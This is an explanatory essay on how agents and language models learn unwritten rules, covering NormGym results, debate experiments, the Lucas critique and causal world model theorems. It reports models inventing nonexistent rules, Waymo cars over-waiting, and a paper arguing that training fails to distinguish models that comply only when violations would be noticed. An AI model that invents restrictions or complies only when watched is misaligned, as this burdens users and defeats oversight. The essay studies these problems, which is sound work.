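Changing the threshold for accepting a rule reduces one of these errors but increases the other. The newcomer could have adopted the duty to pay by accepting rules at a belief of 0.4 instead of 0.95, but it would also have adopted more false rules. To reduce both errors at once, a learner needs better evidence or a better model of what people would otherwise do.

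Inventing a rule can cause harm, just as missing one can. In a half-empty café, leaving a chair free for no reason harms no one, while taking the owner's chair causes offence. But in a full café, a customer with a bad knee may have to stand because of an imaginary rule. The Waymo cars that waited for confirmation in San Francisco also added to the traffic jams.

An invented prohibition is also probably harder to correct than a missed rule. A learner that breaks a real rule may be rebuked, which is evidence that the rule exists, but one that obeys an imaginary rule never tries the action and so doesn't find out that it is allowed. Other people have little reason to comment on its restraint. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan did not include rebukes in their experiments, but they note that sanctions could provide evidence of a rule as well as a motive to follow it.

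An invented rule can spread among learners. In another experiment, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan put three learners together with no experienced agents and no rules. The learners tried out possible rules, saw each other complying and became more confident in them. They often came to agree on rules that served no purpose, and one of the most common was the ban on moving when the river is more than 55% polluted. By then, a learner who inferred the ban was no longer simply mistaken about the others, because they were following it. Hart would probably still hesitate to call it a social rule, since none of the agents could criticise another for breaking it.

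## Language models joining a group with a hidden rule

The simulated apple collectors could not rebuke one another. In most real groups, people react when somebody breaks a rule, and one reaction can reveal an expectation that stays hidden for years while everyone meets it.

The sociologist Harold Garfinkel provoked such reactions on purpose. In *Studies in the routine grounds of everyday activities* (1964), Garfinkel described exercises that sociologists now call breaching experiments. Some students behaved like lodgers in their own homes and were carefully formal with their parents. Others asked friends to explain ordinary remarks. According to Quality Research International's *Researching the Real World*, a guide to social research, most of the families were not amused, even after the students explained themselves. One student's sister replied, "Please, no more of these experiments. We're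 not rats, you know."

Lehn (2017), in *Ethnomethodology*, uses Garfinkel's phrase "seen but unnoticed" for the features of everyday life that such exercises uncover. Few families could have told a visitor in advance that a daughter mustn't be too polite to her mother, and recordings of a thousand ordinary dinners wouldn't make the rule obvious either. The reaction to a breach shows that there is an expectation but may not reveal what it is. For example, a mother might ask whether her daughter is ill without saying what seemed wrong.

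### What a sanction adds

Suppose a café has a left, a right and a back door, and a newcomer wonders whether there is a rule about which one to use when leaving. There may be no rule, or the rule may require one door or forbid one. Each row of the table adds to the evidence in the rows above it.

| What the newcomer sees | Explanations that still fit |
|---|---|
| Everyone leaves by the left door, and nobody objects | No rule; only the left door is allowed; the back door is forbidden; the right door is forbidden |
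| Somebody leaves by the back door, and the others object | Only the left door is allowed; the back door is forbidden |
| Somebody leaves by the right door, and the others object | Only the left door is allowed |

No number of further departures by the left door would eliminate any of the four explanations in the first row, but two objections settle the question. It would also have been settled if nobody had objected to the person who used the right door, because the rule would then have to be that the back door is forbidden. A learner needs both objections, which show that something is forbidden, and acts that pass without comment, which show that those acts are allowed.

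*Normative competence* is the ability to work out a group's rules from its behaviour and sanctions, and to act on them. To test for it, researchers need rules that a model can't have learned in training. A model that keeps quiet in a simulated library may have learned to do so from text about libraries. Researchers therefore use *silly rules*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' term for rules whose content makes no practical difference to anyone. Real groups have many of these, such as dress codes, greetings and perhaps the dark feathers on Awá arrows, and people often enforce them as seriously as rules that prevent harm.

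Silly rules, which serve no purpose, make a clean test but an unusually hard one. A new employee who sees colleagues tiptoe past a sleeping patient can guess the rule from its purpose, and a model can use what it has read to guess familiar but unstated limits. Neither method works for silly rules, so a low score on them doesn't mean that a model would do equally badly in an ordinary workplace.

### Fifty arbitrary rules

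*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts language models in a simulated café, drawn as a grid. A model controls a newcomer with an errand, such as taking a seat and then leaving, and simple planning programs control the other agents. One hidden rule applies to everybody. Any agent that breaks the rule loses 20 points and is marked with a red X for one step. The whole errand is worth 20 points, so one violation cancels the reward.

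The newcomer has 200 steps to learn the rule. At each step, it sees the scene, chooses a move and writes down its current guess. At least one of the other agents always ignores the rule, so the newcomer can see another agent break it.

The researchers then fix the newcomer's final guess and test the newcomer on three new errands in the same café and three in another place, such as a bank or a library. The shortest route always breaks the rule, so a newcomer can't comply by luck. A planner that ignored the rules finished every errand and broke the rule every time. The main score, *joint success*, is the share of errands that the newcomer finishes without breaking the rule. The table gives the scores for the familiar café.

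| Type of rule (number of rules) | Example | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol, told the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access (12) | Nobody may leave by the bottom door | 69.4% | 69.4% | 36.1% | 100% |
| Procedure (11) | Agents may move only on even-numbered turns | 48.5% | 45.5% | 0% | 84.8% |
| Coordination (16) | The queue at the counter forms a zigzag | 66.7% | 20.8% | 37.5% | 91.7% |
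| Allocation (11) | Each shirt colour has its own seating area | 30.3% | 48.5% | 15.2% | 84.8% |
| All (50) | | 55.3% | 44.0% | 24.0% | 90.7% |

Four smaller models with downloadable weights scored between 0% and 3.3%. In unfamiliar places, Claude Opus 5 still scored 51.3%, so most of what it had learned carried over.

The last column shows that finding the rule was the main difficulty. GPT-5.6 Sol's score more than doubled once the researchers told it the rule. Many of the office agents that Lee and colleagues tested broke rules they had read, but they couldn't finish their work without doing so. NormGym always has a permitted way to finish.

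Li and colleagues also report a human score of 88%, but it counts only the best attempt at each rule. Fifty people each attempted two rules from a random selection of 25, which makes about four attempts per rule. Suppose, for simplicity, that every attempt either succeeds or fails, with the same chance of success each time. If that chance is 41%, the probability that at least one of four attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.59⁴, or about 88%. So the score shows that people can solve the test, which is what it was meant to show, but not that the average person does better than Claude Opus 5.

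The researchers also trained small neural networks by trial and error, using a separate network for each rule and a million steps of practice. Without penalties, these networks finished nearly all their errands in the familiar café but usually broke the rule. With penalties, they spent more than half their steps waiting, and in about a fifth of the tests they only waited. Their joint success, which counts only tests where the network both finished the errand and followed the rule, was 8.0% or 12.7%, depending on the design. The score requires a finished errand because an agent that stands still rarely breaks a rule.

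### Overlooking what goes unpunished

The language models' guesses about the hidden rule improved most after their own violations, less after they saw someone else break the rule, and hardly at all after they saw others comply. Between steps 40 and 96 of one run, GPT-5.6 Sol guessed that nobody may move within a distance of six from an agent in another group. Every violation in NormGym draws a red X, so a single such move without one was enough to refute the guess. Other agents made 173 of these moves during that time, and none drew a red X, but the model changed its guess only at step 96, after it was penalized for its own move.

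Part of this pattern may come from how the test presents evidence. The model's memory covered the last ten steps, so it would have had only about 30 of the 173 moves available at once. A sanction against the newcomer also appeared in words in the prompt, whereas the red X on another agent appeared in the picture. This difference could make the newcomer's own mistakes easier to learn from. The presentation doesn't fully explain the failure, though, because the memory included the other agents' recent positions.

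Most of the human participants said they learned the rule by watching others, or by a mixture of watching and breaking it themselves, though these self-reports may be inaccurate. Being able to learn by watching would matter in a care home, where a robot that has to disturb a resident before it learns where not to walk is much less useful than one that can learn from a colleague's mistake.

The stronger models' guesses improved quickly over the first 50 steps and then largely stopped improving, although the models kept breaking rules. Many guesses also included rules that didn't exist. Claude Opus 5 often listed four or more rules, and 43% of the rules it listed were invented. In one case, it correctly described how the queue should bend to the left, but added a compulsory exit route and several forbidden areas. Inventing rules did little to lower its score in this test, because a newcomer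 that obeys an imaginary rule can still get full marks if it finishes the errand.

The researchers tried to teach a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, the missing skill. They trained it on 33 rules and tested it on the other 17. The most successful version practised choosing permitted moves and judging whether other agents' moves broke the rule. Its accuracy at judging moves rose from 53.4%, little better than guessing, to 83.6%, but its joint success rose only from zero to 13.7% (7 of 51 errands).

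After training, the model still barely changed its guesses in response to what happened to others. It had become better at judging a move when asked, but it still didn't look for evidence while running an errand. A larger model might benefit more from the same training, but the researchers didn't test this.

### Copying habits along with the rule

Wynn and colleagues used a sanction that is harder to interpret than a red X. A newcomer answers difficult exam questions alongside two other language models, and does better when it can read their reasoning. The other models share their reasoning only if the newcomer's last message follows a hidden rule. Otherwise they reply "No response." The 48 rules are all about how to write. For example, a message may have to contain a star, begin with "Great question!" or use the made-up word "drendal" instead of "and".

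The newcomer was Gemma-3 4B, a very small model by current standards. Over 50 questions, it mostly watched at first and then took part more and more often. Its instructions didn't mention a rule, only that it should find constructive ways to restart the discussion if the others were unwilling to engage. A newcomer might reasonably respond to silence by being friendlier, but the others would still refuse to answer.

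The newcomer rarely followed the rule when it had only a memory of its last ten debates, and its accuracy on the exam questions stayed below 30%. The same set-up largely failed even with a version of Claude Sonnet, a much more capable model. The researchers then added a second model that edited each message before the newcomer sent it. This helped a lot, perhaps partly because the second model was told to look for a pattern or a rule.

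Success depended on both the model that did the editing and the kind of rule. On average, messages edited by Gemma 4 31B followed the rule 69% of the time, compared with 35% for GPT-5 nano. The average was 61% for rules that required only a small insertion, such as a symbol, and 17% for rules that required a word an exact number of times. A model may have learned that "true" must appear exactly twice and still miscount, so not every failure means that it hadn't learned the rule.

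Next, the researchers gave the other agents some harmless habits. In one example, the rule required a lightning-bolt symbol, while individual agents also habitually used a star, the word "side" or the made-up word "velmish". An editor concluded that every message must contain all four. In another example, the rule required a star, and the editor concluded that it required "velmish". Editors that followed the rule more often generally also copied more of the habits.

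When copying has no downside, it is sensible for a newcomer to include all four items, because that satisfies the rule whichever one it is. Similarly, an apprentice who copies every step of making an Awá arrow won't offend anyone. Children also copy pointless actions, often because they think the actions are rules. But Wynn and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which preschool children copied fewer pointless actions when copying had a downside.

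The researchers therefore limited messages to 200 words and gave the other agents long-winded habits, such as opening with a 14-line sonnet, so that copying the habits would use up much of the limit. Both the newcomer and its editor knew about the limit. Accuracy and rule-following fell steeply in nearly every version, and both fell by more than half with Gemma 4 31B as the editor. The newcomer would have lost little if the editor had dropped the sonnet and kept the rule. Wynn and colleagues conclude that the models imitate without distinguishing rules from habits. The drop fits that explanation but is indirect evidence, since long, cluttered examples could also make a rule harder to find.

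The newcomer could have found the rule by experiment. If a message with all four items gets a reply, and only one of them is necessary, the newcomer can leave out one item at a time. A refusal identifies the necessary item, and if three different omissions all get replies, the fourth item is the necessary one. This takes at most three messages and one refusal. The newcomer could also learn from observing other agents, without risking a refusal. If an agent never uses a star and still belongs to the group, stars are optional.

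### Two findings about imitation

Li and colleagues also tested imitation, with a more encouraging result. They took eight rules on which GPT-5.6 Sol had a perfect score and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every move. The model kept its perfect score on six of the eight and never mistook the habit for the rule. Its performance fell on the other two. In one, it took the pauses as a sign of rules about queueing and giving way, and missed the real rule against using the bottom door.

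The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Wynn and colleagues counted every copied habit as an error. Li and colleagues mainly checked whether the newcomer still obeyed the real rule, so a newcomer that obeyed it and also copied the pauses could have scored full marks. Li and colleagues also used a much stronger model and chose rules it had already mastered. Claude Opus 5 guessed many rules that didn't exist, which suggests that strong models also have trouble separating a rule from its surroundings.

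The sanctions also differed in how clearly they showed their cause, and the debate is more like ordinary life in this respect. A red X follows a single move, so the newcomer knows almost exactly what caused it, but "No response" follows an entire message, and any of its words, symbols or omissions could be the reason.

In both studies, however, the models made too little use of the fact that nobody objected when agents broke a supposed rule. GPT-5.6 Sol could have rejected its wrong guess because other agents did what it thought was forbidden and weren't punished. The editors could have rejected the star because some agents left it out and weren't excluded.

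### Rules that nobody can state exactly

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, describe what a newcomer has to learn. In their theory, a behaviour is a norm if a widely shared pattern of sanctioning encourages it or discourages the alternative. The pattern must also be conventional, meaning people repeat it because others did so before. For example, the norm against littering in a park depends on strangers tending to disapprove when someone litters.

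The theory treats a person as something like a language model that continues a pattern from memory. Such a person is sensitive to sanctions if

P(action | memories that include a sanction for it) < P(action | the same memories without the sanction)

People learn from sanctions against others, such as gossip about a stranger who never hears it. Leibo and colleagues therefore conjecture that newcomers will adopt a group's norms by observing its sanctions, including those aimed at others. They assume that the newcomer recognises sanctions and completes patterns in much the same way as the group does. The models in NormGym did learn something from sanctions against others, but less than the conjecture might suggest.

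Recognising a sanction can be difficult, because the ways of showing disapproval are also conventional. Leibo and colleagues retell the story of Jean Briggs, an anthropologist who lived with Inuit people in northern Canada. Briggs missed repeated warnings against displaying emotion in public, so her hosts had to use stronger and stronger ones. NormGym avoids this problem for newcomers by marking every violation with the same red X.

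The theory also distinguishes *explicit norms*, which people can state in standard words, from *implicit norms*, which they can't. Most people can tell when someone is standing too close, but they would give different answers if asked for the correct distance. Explicit and implicit norms can conflict. If the speed limit is 65 miles per hour but everybody drives at 75, a driver who keeps to the limit may get honked at.

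Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* that implicit norms guide most social behaviour. On their account, an explicit norm affects behaviour when a person recalls it, while an implicit norm has become part of the network that produces the behaviour. This would explain why people enforce rules consistently but often struggle to justify them, and why Garfinkel had to break expectations to find them.

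If the theory is right, asking a newcomer to write down the rule tests only part of what people learn. A model's weights don't change during its 200 steps in NormGym, so it has to carry what it learned into the tests as a written guess. A written guess works for "leave by the left door" but would work less well for how close to stand to someone. In the debate experiment, the editing method with the best average rewrote messages to resemble the group's without ever stating a rule. This fits the theory, though the method would also reproduce habits that nobody enforces.

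### Violations that nobody notices

In NormGym, an unpunished move is certainly allowed, because the community notices every violation. Real groups miss many violations. Suppose people notice each one independently with a probability of 10%. Then 173 unpunished moves in a row are about 80 million times as likely if such moves are allowed as if they are forbidden. If people notice only 1% of violations, the factor is 1/0.99¹⁷³, or about 5.7, so the same 173 moves give a newcomer little reason to conclude that such moves are allowed.

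Missed violations also limit what rewards and penalties can teach. Baum, Binkytė and colleagues argue in *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) that training which penalises only noticed violations can't favour a model that always complies over one that complies only when a violation would be noticed.

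## Using knowledge of the generating process to predict failures

Someone who knows why people behave as they do can sometimes foresee where a record of their behaviour will mislead. Even without seeing the log, the café's owner could have warned the developers that customers treat the last free chair differently from the others. Economists faced the same problem in the 1970s, when governments used statistical models of the economy to choose policies.

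### The Lucas critique

Many of these models included the Phillips curve, a pattern in which unemployment tends to be low when inflation is high. The economist Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that it was a mistake to infer from this pattern that a government could keep unemployment low by accepting permanently higher inflation. People's decisions depend on the policy they expect, so a relation fitted under one policy can fail under another. Economists call this argument the *Lucas critique*.

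In Lucas's version of the curve, a seller whose prices rise can't tell at once whether customers want more of the goods or whether all prices are going up. Higher demand is a reason to produce more, but general inflation isn't. The seller has to guess, and produces a little more whenever prices rise faster than expected. In simplified form:

output above its normal level = k × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

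Suppose k is 0.5 and people expect 2% inflation for twenty years. In a year with 4% inflation, output is 1% above normal. A statistician who has only the inflation and output figures will find a reliable relation between them and predict that 6% inflation will raise output to 2% above normal. That is correct for one year, when the higher inflation is a surprise. If the government keeps inflation at 6%, people come to expect it, and output returns to normal.

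The statistician's model had no term for expectations, but it could predict well without one while they stayed at 2%. Lucas therefore argued that success in short-term forecasting is no evidence that a model can compare policies. Even k may change, because sellers who are used to volatile prices learn to ignore more of each rise.

Lucas also examined a tax credit for businesses that buy equipment. Earlier researchers had assumed that businesses expected the credit to last, but a business that expects it to end soon has a strong reason to buy now. Using plausible costs, Lucas calculated that a frequent but short-lived credit could have about seven times the immediate effect of a permanent one. If the credit typically lasted a year and then disappeared for five, the immediate effect would be about 4.5 times that of a permanent credit. The amount is the same in each case, so a model given only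 the amount can't distinguish them.

Fort Knox, the American gold depository, is a more extreme example. It has many guards and has never been robbed. A model fitted to its records would find no link between the numbers of guards and robberies, and might recommend dismissing the guards to save money. But the records fit two explanations: the guards deter thieves, or thieves have no interest in gold. Anyone who knows a little about thieves can predict that they would try to rob it if the guards left, but would need to know much more to estimate how many guards are enough.

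### Opening the gearbox

Wentworth's blog post *Gears vs Behavior* uses a mechanical example to distinguish models of a system's behaviour from models of its inner parts. A closed box has a crank on one side and a wheel on the other. Hundreds of teams fit models to hundreds of thousands of measurements, and a combination of the best models predicts the wheel's motion from the crank's very precisely. The combined model contains no information about what is in the box, and either three gears or five could produce the same motion.

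Wentworth calls a model of the box's inner parts a *gears-level model*. It could predict every turn of the wheel and still be proved wrong when somebody opened the box. Such a model is useful when conditions change, for example when somebody attaches a motor that turns the crank faster than any hand, or flips a switch on the lid for the first time. A person who can see the gears can check what the switch does, but the earlier measurements contain no evidence about it.

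Wentworth thinks someone who knows the gears would have no trouble with the motor. This seems a little optimistic, because a gear diagram shows how fast the wheel should turn but not when the teeth will break.

Behaviour can reveal something about the inner parts, especially when combined with other knowledge. If the wheel's motion depends only on the crank's current motion, the box probably doesn't contain a heavy flywheel, which would keep spinning after the crank stopped. Wentworth also describes a pair of dice that the astronomer Rudolf Wolf rolled 20,000 times in the 19th century. The physicist E. T. Jaynes combined the results with knowledge of how people make dice, and inferred that one die was slightly shorter along one axis. Anyone who found the die could check this with calipers.

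The easiest way to learn an unwritten rule is often to ask. The café's barista could probably say whose chair it is. As MacIver pointed out, people sometimes give a flattering account of their rules, so the answer still needs checking.

### Predicting an AI from its past decisions

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) examine how well an observer who cannot see an AI's inner workings can predict its decisions in a new setting after watching it in a familiar one. They assume that the AI knows the effects of its decisions in the familiar setting and chooses whatever it expects to work best.

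In one of the paper's examples, an AI chooses between treatments A and B. The result also depends on blood pressure, which is good in 40% of patients. The AI then moves to a group of patients who all take a second drug that makes their blood pressure good. The table gives the share of patients who do well under two causal explanations that both fit the original data perfectly.

| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
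|---|---|---|
| Original patients, either explanation | 40% | 60% |
| With the second drug, explanation 1 | 20% | 80% |
| With the second drug, explanation 2 | 80% | 40% |

An AI that learned explanation 1 would keep choosing B, and one that learned explanation 2 would switch to A. Its past decisions don't show which explanation it learned. The problem is the 60% of patients whose blood pressure wasn't good before, because nobody has seen how they respond to either treatment when their blood pressure is good.

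An observer can predict the AI's choice more reliably if the new setting is mostly familiar. Suppose 95% of the original patients already had good blood pressure, and B worked for 80% of them and A for 40%. These patients alone would give B a lead of 38 percentage points in overall success rate. The other 5% could reduce that lead by at most 5 points, so the AI would certainly choose B.

Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer who knows something will change, but not how, can't use the AI's past behaviour to rule out any decision. Watching the AI in several environments narrows the possibilities, and knowing which variables influence which can narrow them too. In this sense, someone who knows the generating process can foresee more than someone who has only inputs and outputs.

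### What an agent that adapts must have learned

A *causal model* specifies which variables influence which others, and how strongly, so it can predict what happens when somebody changes one of them. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent that performs well under a wide enough range of changes must have learned an approximate causal model of the generating process. Their theorem has several conditions:

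- The agent's decision affects its score directly, without first changing the environment. A weather forecaster meets this condition but a driver doesn't.
- The best decision depends on the state of the environment. Otherwise the agent could do well by always making the same choice.
- The agent performs well after any change that alters a variable without reference to the others, such as fixing it at one value or adding 2 to it. It also performs well when such changes happen at random with known probabilities.
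- The agent receives a description of each change.
- The environment isn't one of a few finely balanced exceptions, for example one where a variable affects how much the score varies but never its average.

The proof reconstructs the causal model from the points at which the agent's decision switches. Suppose an agent earns a point for correctly predicting rain or dry weather, and usually predicts dry. In a simulation, researchers make it rain with probability q and otherwise leave the weather alone. If the normal chance of rain is p, the new chance is

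q + (1 − q) × p

The best prediction changes to rain when the probability of rain passes one half. If the agent switches at q = 0.375, p must be 0.2. Richens and Everitt then apply similar reasoning to the causes of rain, and to the causes of those causes, until they have covered everything that affects the score.

If the agent scores slightly below the best possible, the reconstructed model is slightly wrong and may omit weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also show that, conversely, an accurate causal model is enough to make good decisions after such changes.

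Records of which symptoms and diseases occur together generally don't show which causes which. The theorem therefore implies that no training method can guarantee an agent that copes with all these changes from such records alone, without further assumptions. To work in a ward where every patient has had an unfamiliar treatment, a doctor or a medical AI needs to know how the treatment, the diseases and the symptoms affect one another.

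But the theorem doesn't show which change will make a particular model fail. It can't show that a model is safe either, because someone would first have to establish that the model handles all the changes.

### Objections and extensions

The blog post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* praises the theorem but objects to several of its assumptions. One is that the agent receives a description of each change, whereas real agents have to notice changes through their senses. One of the theorem's authors replied in the comments that adapting without a description is harder, so an agent that can do it must know at least as much as one that receives the description. This answers that objection but gives no reason to expect that real agents can adapt as widely as the theorem assumes.

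The post also calls the condition that decisions leave the environment unchanged "pretty major". Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, have since proved a version of the result for agents whose actions affect their environment, such as a robot that moves around a factory and uses tools.

Another objection is that the term "world model" is misleading. The theorem shows that someone could reconstruct a causal model from the agent's decisions, but the agent needn't contain a separate part that represents one. The reconstruction also depends on the questions asked. Someone could ask the same agent about salt and stiff arteries, or about diet and life expectancy, and obtain a different model each time. This objection seems right, and it means the theorem offers little guidance on what to look for inside a network.

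A related result concerns new goals in an unchanged environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can pursue goals with many steps, such as visiting a series of places in order. Let P be the probability that an action in one situation leads to a particular next situation. They prove that the agent's choices reveal P with an error of at most

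√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Here n is the number of steps in the longest goals, and the agent succeeds at every goal at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent.

Suppose n is 101 and the agent succeeds at least half as often as the best possible one. If P is 0.5, the error is at most 0.1. If P is 0.001, the error is at most 0.0063, which is about six times P. The agent could then behave as if the event were impossible, or about seven times as likely as it is. A competent agent may therefore have learned very little about rare events, and many unwritten rules matter only in rare situations.

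An agent that only has to get the next result right need not have learned any of these probabilities. Richens and colleagues also point out that coping with a changed environment requires more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the old one. For example, an agent may plan well because it has learned that rain and wet pavements occur together, but when somebody hoses the pavement, it needs to know which one causes the other.

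Their proof assumes that the agent can see everything relevant and that the environment never changes. In an experiment with 20 possible situations, they still recovered a fairly accurate model from agents that failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to environments the agent can only partly see, and to less general agents.

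### Three rules behind the same test score

A good test score may not help a developer much in predicting what a model will do in a new setting. A training procedure is *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) treats this as a general problem for the field.

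*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* describes 270 small transformers trained to accept or reject strings of brackets. The strings to accept had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and were correctly nested, like (()()), while the strings to reject broke both rules. A model could therefore get every answer right either by counting brackets or by checking that they nested. All 270 models scored at least 99% on held-out strings of this kind.

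The researchers then tried strings such as `)(()`, which has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but isn't correctly nested. Some models accepted nearly all of these strings, which fits the counting rule, and others mostly rejected them, which fits the nesting rule. A third group accepted a string if it began with an opening bracket.

These models can't have relied on the opening bracket during the ordinary test, because that rule would have misclassified many of the strings. The researchers suspect that the models learned the rule early in training and later learned to suppress it, but only on familiar strings. The rule, which the ordinary test did not reveal, survived only in single-layer models trained without a common penalty on large weights.

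### Attention patterns as a warning sign

The researchers next tested whether they could use a model's inner workings on familiar strings to predict which rule it would follow on new ones. A transformer contains *attention heads*, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier symbol. In a correctly nested string, closing brackets never outnumber opening ones, counting from the left. Some heads treated the points where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones differently from the rest of the string.

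Among two-layer models and among three-layer models, those with such a head were more likely to follow the nesting rule on new strings. One-layer models had no such heads and never learned the rule. The attention patterns also improved predictions when the researchers already knew a model's size and training settings.

These heads look like the part of the model that checks nesting. To test this, the researchers forced every head to attend equally to all earlier symbols. The result depended on what the heads had been doing:

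| Type of head | Behaviour | Effect of removing attention patterns on the nesting rule |
|---|---|---|
| Negative-depth detector | Always attends more where closing brackets are ahead | Models follow it less well |
| Sign-matching head | Attends more to one kind of point or the other, depending on how the string ends | Models follow it better |

Models with sign-matching heads tended to follow the nesting rule, even though the heads seem to have interfered with it. The heads may be a side effect of learning to check nesting. They may also work properly on familiar strings but malfunction on new ones, where a quarter of them behaved like negative-depth detectors. The experiment can't confirm either explanation, because it altered all the heads at once and some types often occur together.

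Removing the attention patterns lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.5% on average, but had substantial effects on new ones. The models may have had backup mechanisms that worked only on familiar strings. So if removing part of a model has no effect on ordinary test data, that is only weak evidence that the part is unimportant.

The study is encouraging, but its conditions were unusually favourable. The researchers knew both intended rules, so they knew to look for signs of nesting, just as those who found the force in an orbit model knew to look for it. The nesting researchers also had 270 models on which to check whether the sign worked. A developer with one large language model and an unknown rule has neither advantage.

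### A procedure for finding a missing rule

Someone who knows roughly how people produced the data can use that knowledge to choose what to test:

1. List the rules and other explanations that could have produced the recorded behaviour. People who have recently joined the group are a good source, because they still remember what surprised them.
2. For each explanation, write down what has to stay the same for the behaviour to continue. For the Phillips curve this was expected inflation, and for Fort Knox it is the guards.
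3. Find situations where those things change and the explanations predict different behaviour.
4. Observe what people do in those situations, or in the closest safe ones, and compare it with the model's predictions.

This might have caught the asthma error early if somebody had listed intensive care as something that had to stay the same.

For the café, the list might have three explanations. The predictions assume that customers know about the owner's claim if there is one.

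| Why the chair stays empty | What has to stay the same | Quiet morning with the draught sealed | Full room with the draught |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is the owner's | The owner's claim to it | Stays empty | Stays empty |
| It is in a draught | The cold air | People start to use it | Somebody takes it |
| Regulars are used to other seats | The same regulars | Newcomers may use it | Somebody takes it |

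A full room would show whether the owner's claim is the reason, but the developers may have to wait months for one. They can seal the draught on any quiet morning. Suppose that without the draught the chair would be as popular as the other eleven, so that 1 customer in 12 would take it. The probability that the next 50 customers would all avoid it is then only 1.3% if the draught had been the reason, compared with 100% if everybody respects the owner's claim. That result would favour the owner's claim by a Bayes factor of about 77, whereas the original 10,000 visits fit both explanations equally well. If most of the 50 were regulars, they might still be avoiding the chair out of habit.

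The developers also have to test what the model does, which they can do by giving it an invented entry for a full room and seeing what it predicts. They can foresee one error without running it. The log records only which chair each customer picked, so a model fitted to it cannot predict that somebody will stand or leave.

Some tests are too dangerous to run, such as removing the guards from Fort Knox to see whether thieves come. Investigators could instead study burglaries at less secure buildings or ask convicted thieves how they choose targets. This evidence is weaker than a direct test because a jewellery shop differs from Fort Knox in many ways, but it is better than a record with no cases of gold being left unguarded.

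### When broader data is cheaper than theory

For the café, logging a few busy mornings is probably easier than studying café customs. Broader data can also help when nobody has thought of the right explanation. A model trained on data from a full café could learn that customers leave the chair empty, even if its developers had never heard of the owner.

Wentworth accepts that models of behaviour can predict very well when data is abundant and the system doesn't change. Lucas praised the economic forecasters' record, and noted that they often refitted their equations and corrected them for recent errors. Frequent refitting and correction may be enough if mistakes do little harm and developers can spot them quickly.

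But the developers have to decide which data to add. Ten yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the room is full and whether the owner is in, can combine in 1,024 ways. A log of quiet mornings in fifty more cafés would be much larger and more varied but still contain no full rooms. A rough idea of why people avoid the chair helps the developers choose the few combinations worth recording. Before a government adopts a new policy, it may have no records of how people respond to it, so it has to rely on some theory.

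Theories of the generating process can also be wrong, including the one behind the Lucas critique. Grossman, in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, reports a finding by Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon that the method Lucas and Thomas Sargent proposed for evaluating policy is vulnerable to the same critique. For example, Lucas wanted economists to compare the effects of different fixed policy rules, but if people think the government may soon change its rule, their behaviour under the old one already reflects that possibility.

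Even a well-informed insider can give the wrong explanation. The barista may sincerely say that the chair is reserved for the owner, when the owner sits there only because it is always free. The developers lose a morning if they use this answer to choose a test, but if they build it into the model untested, the model will predict that customers stand beside a chair that anyone may use.
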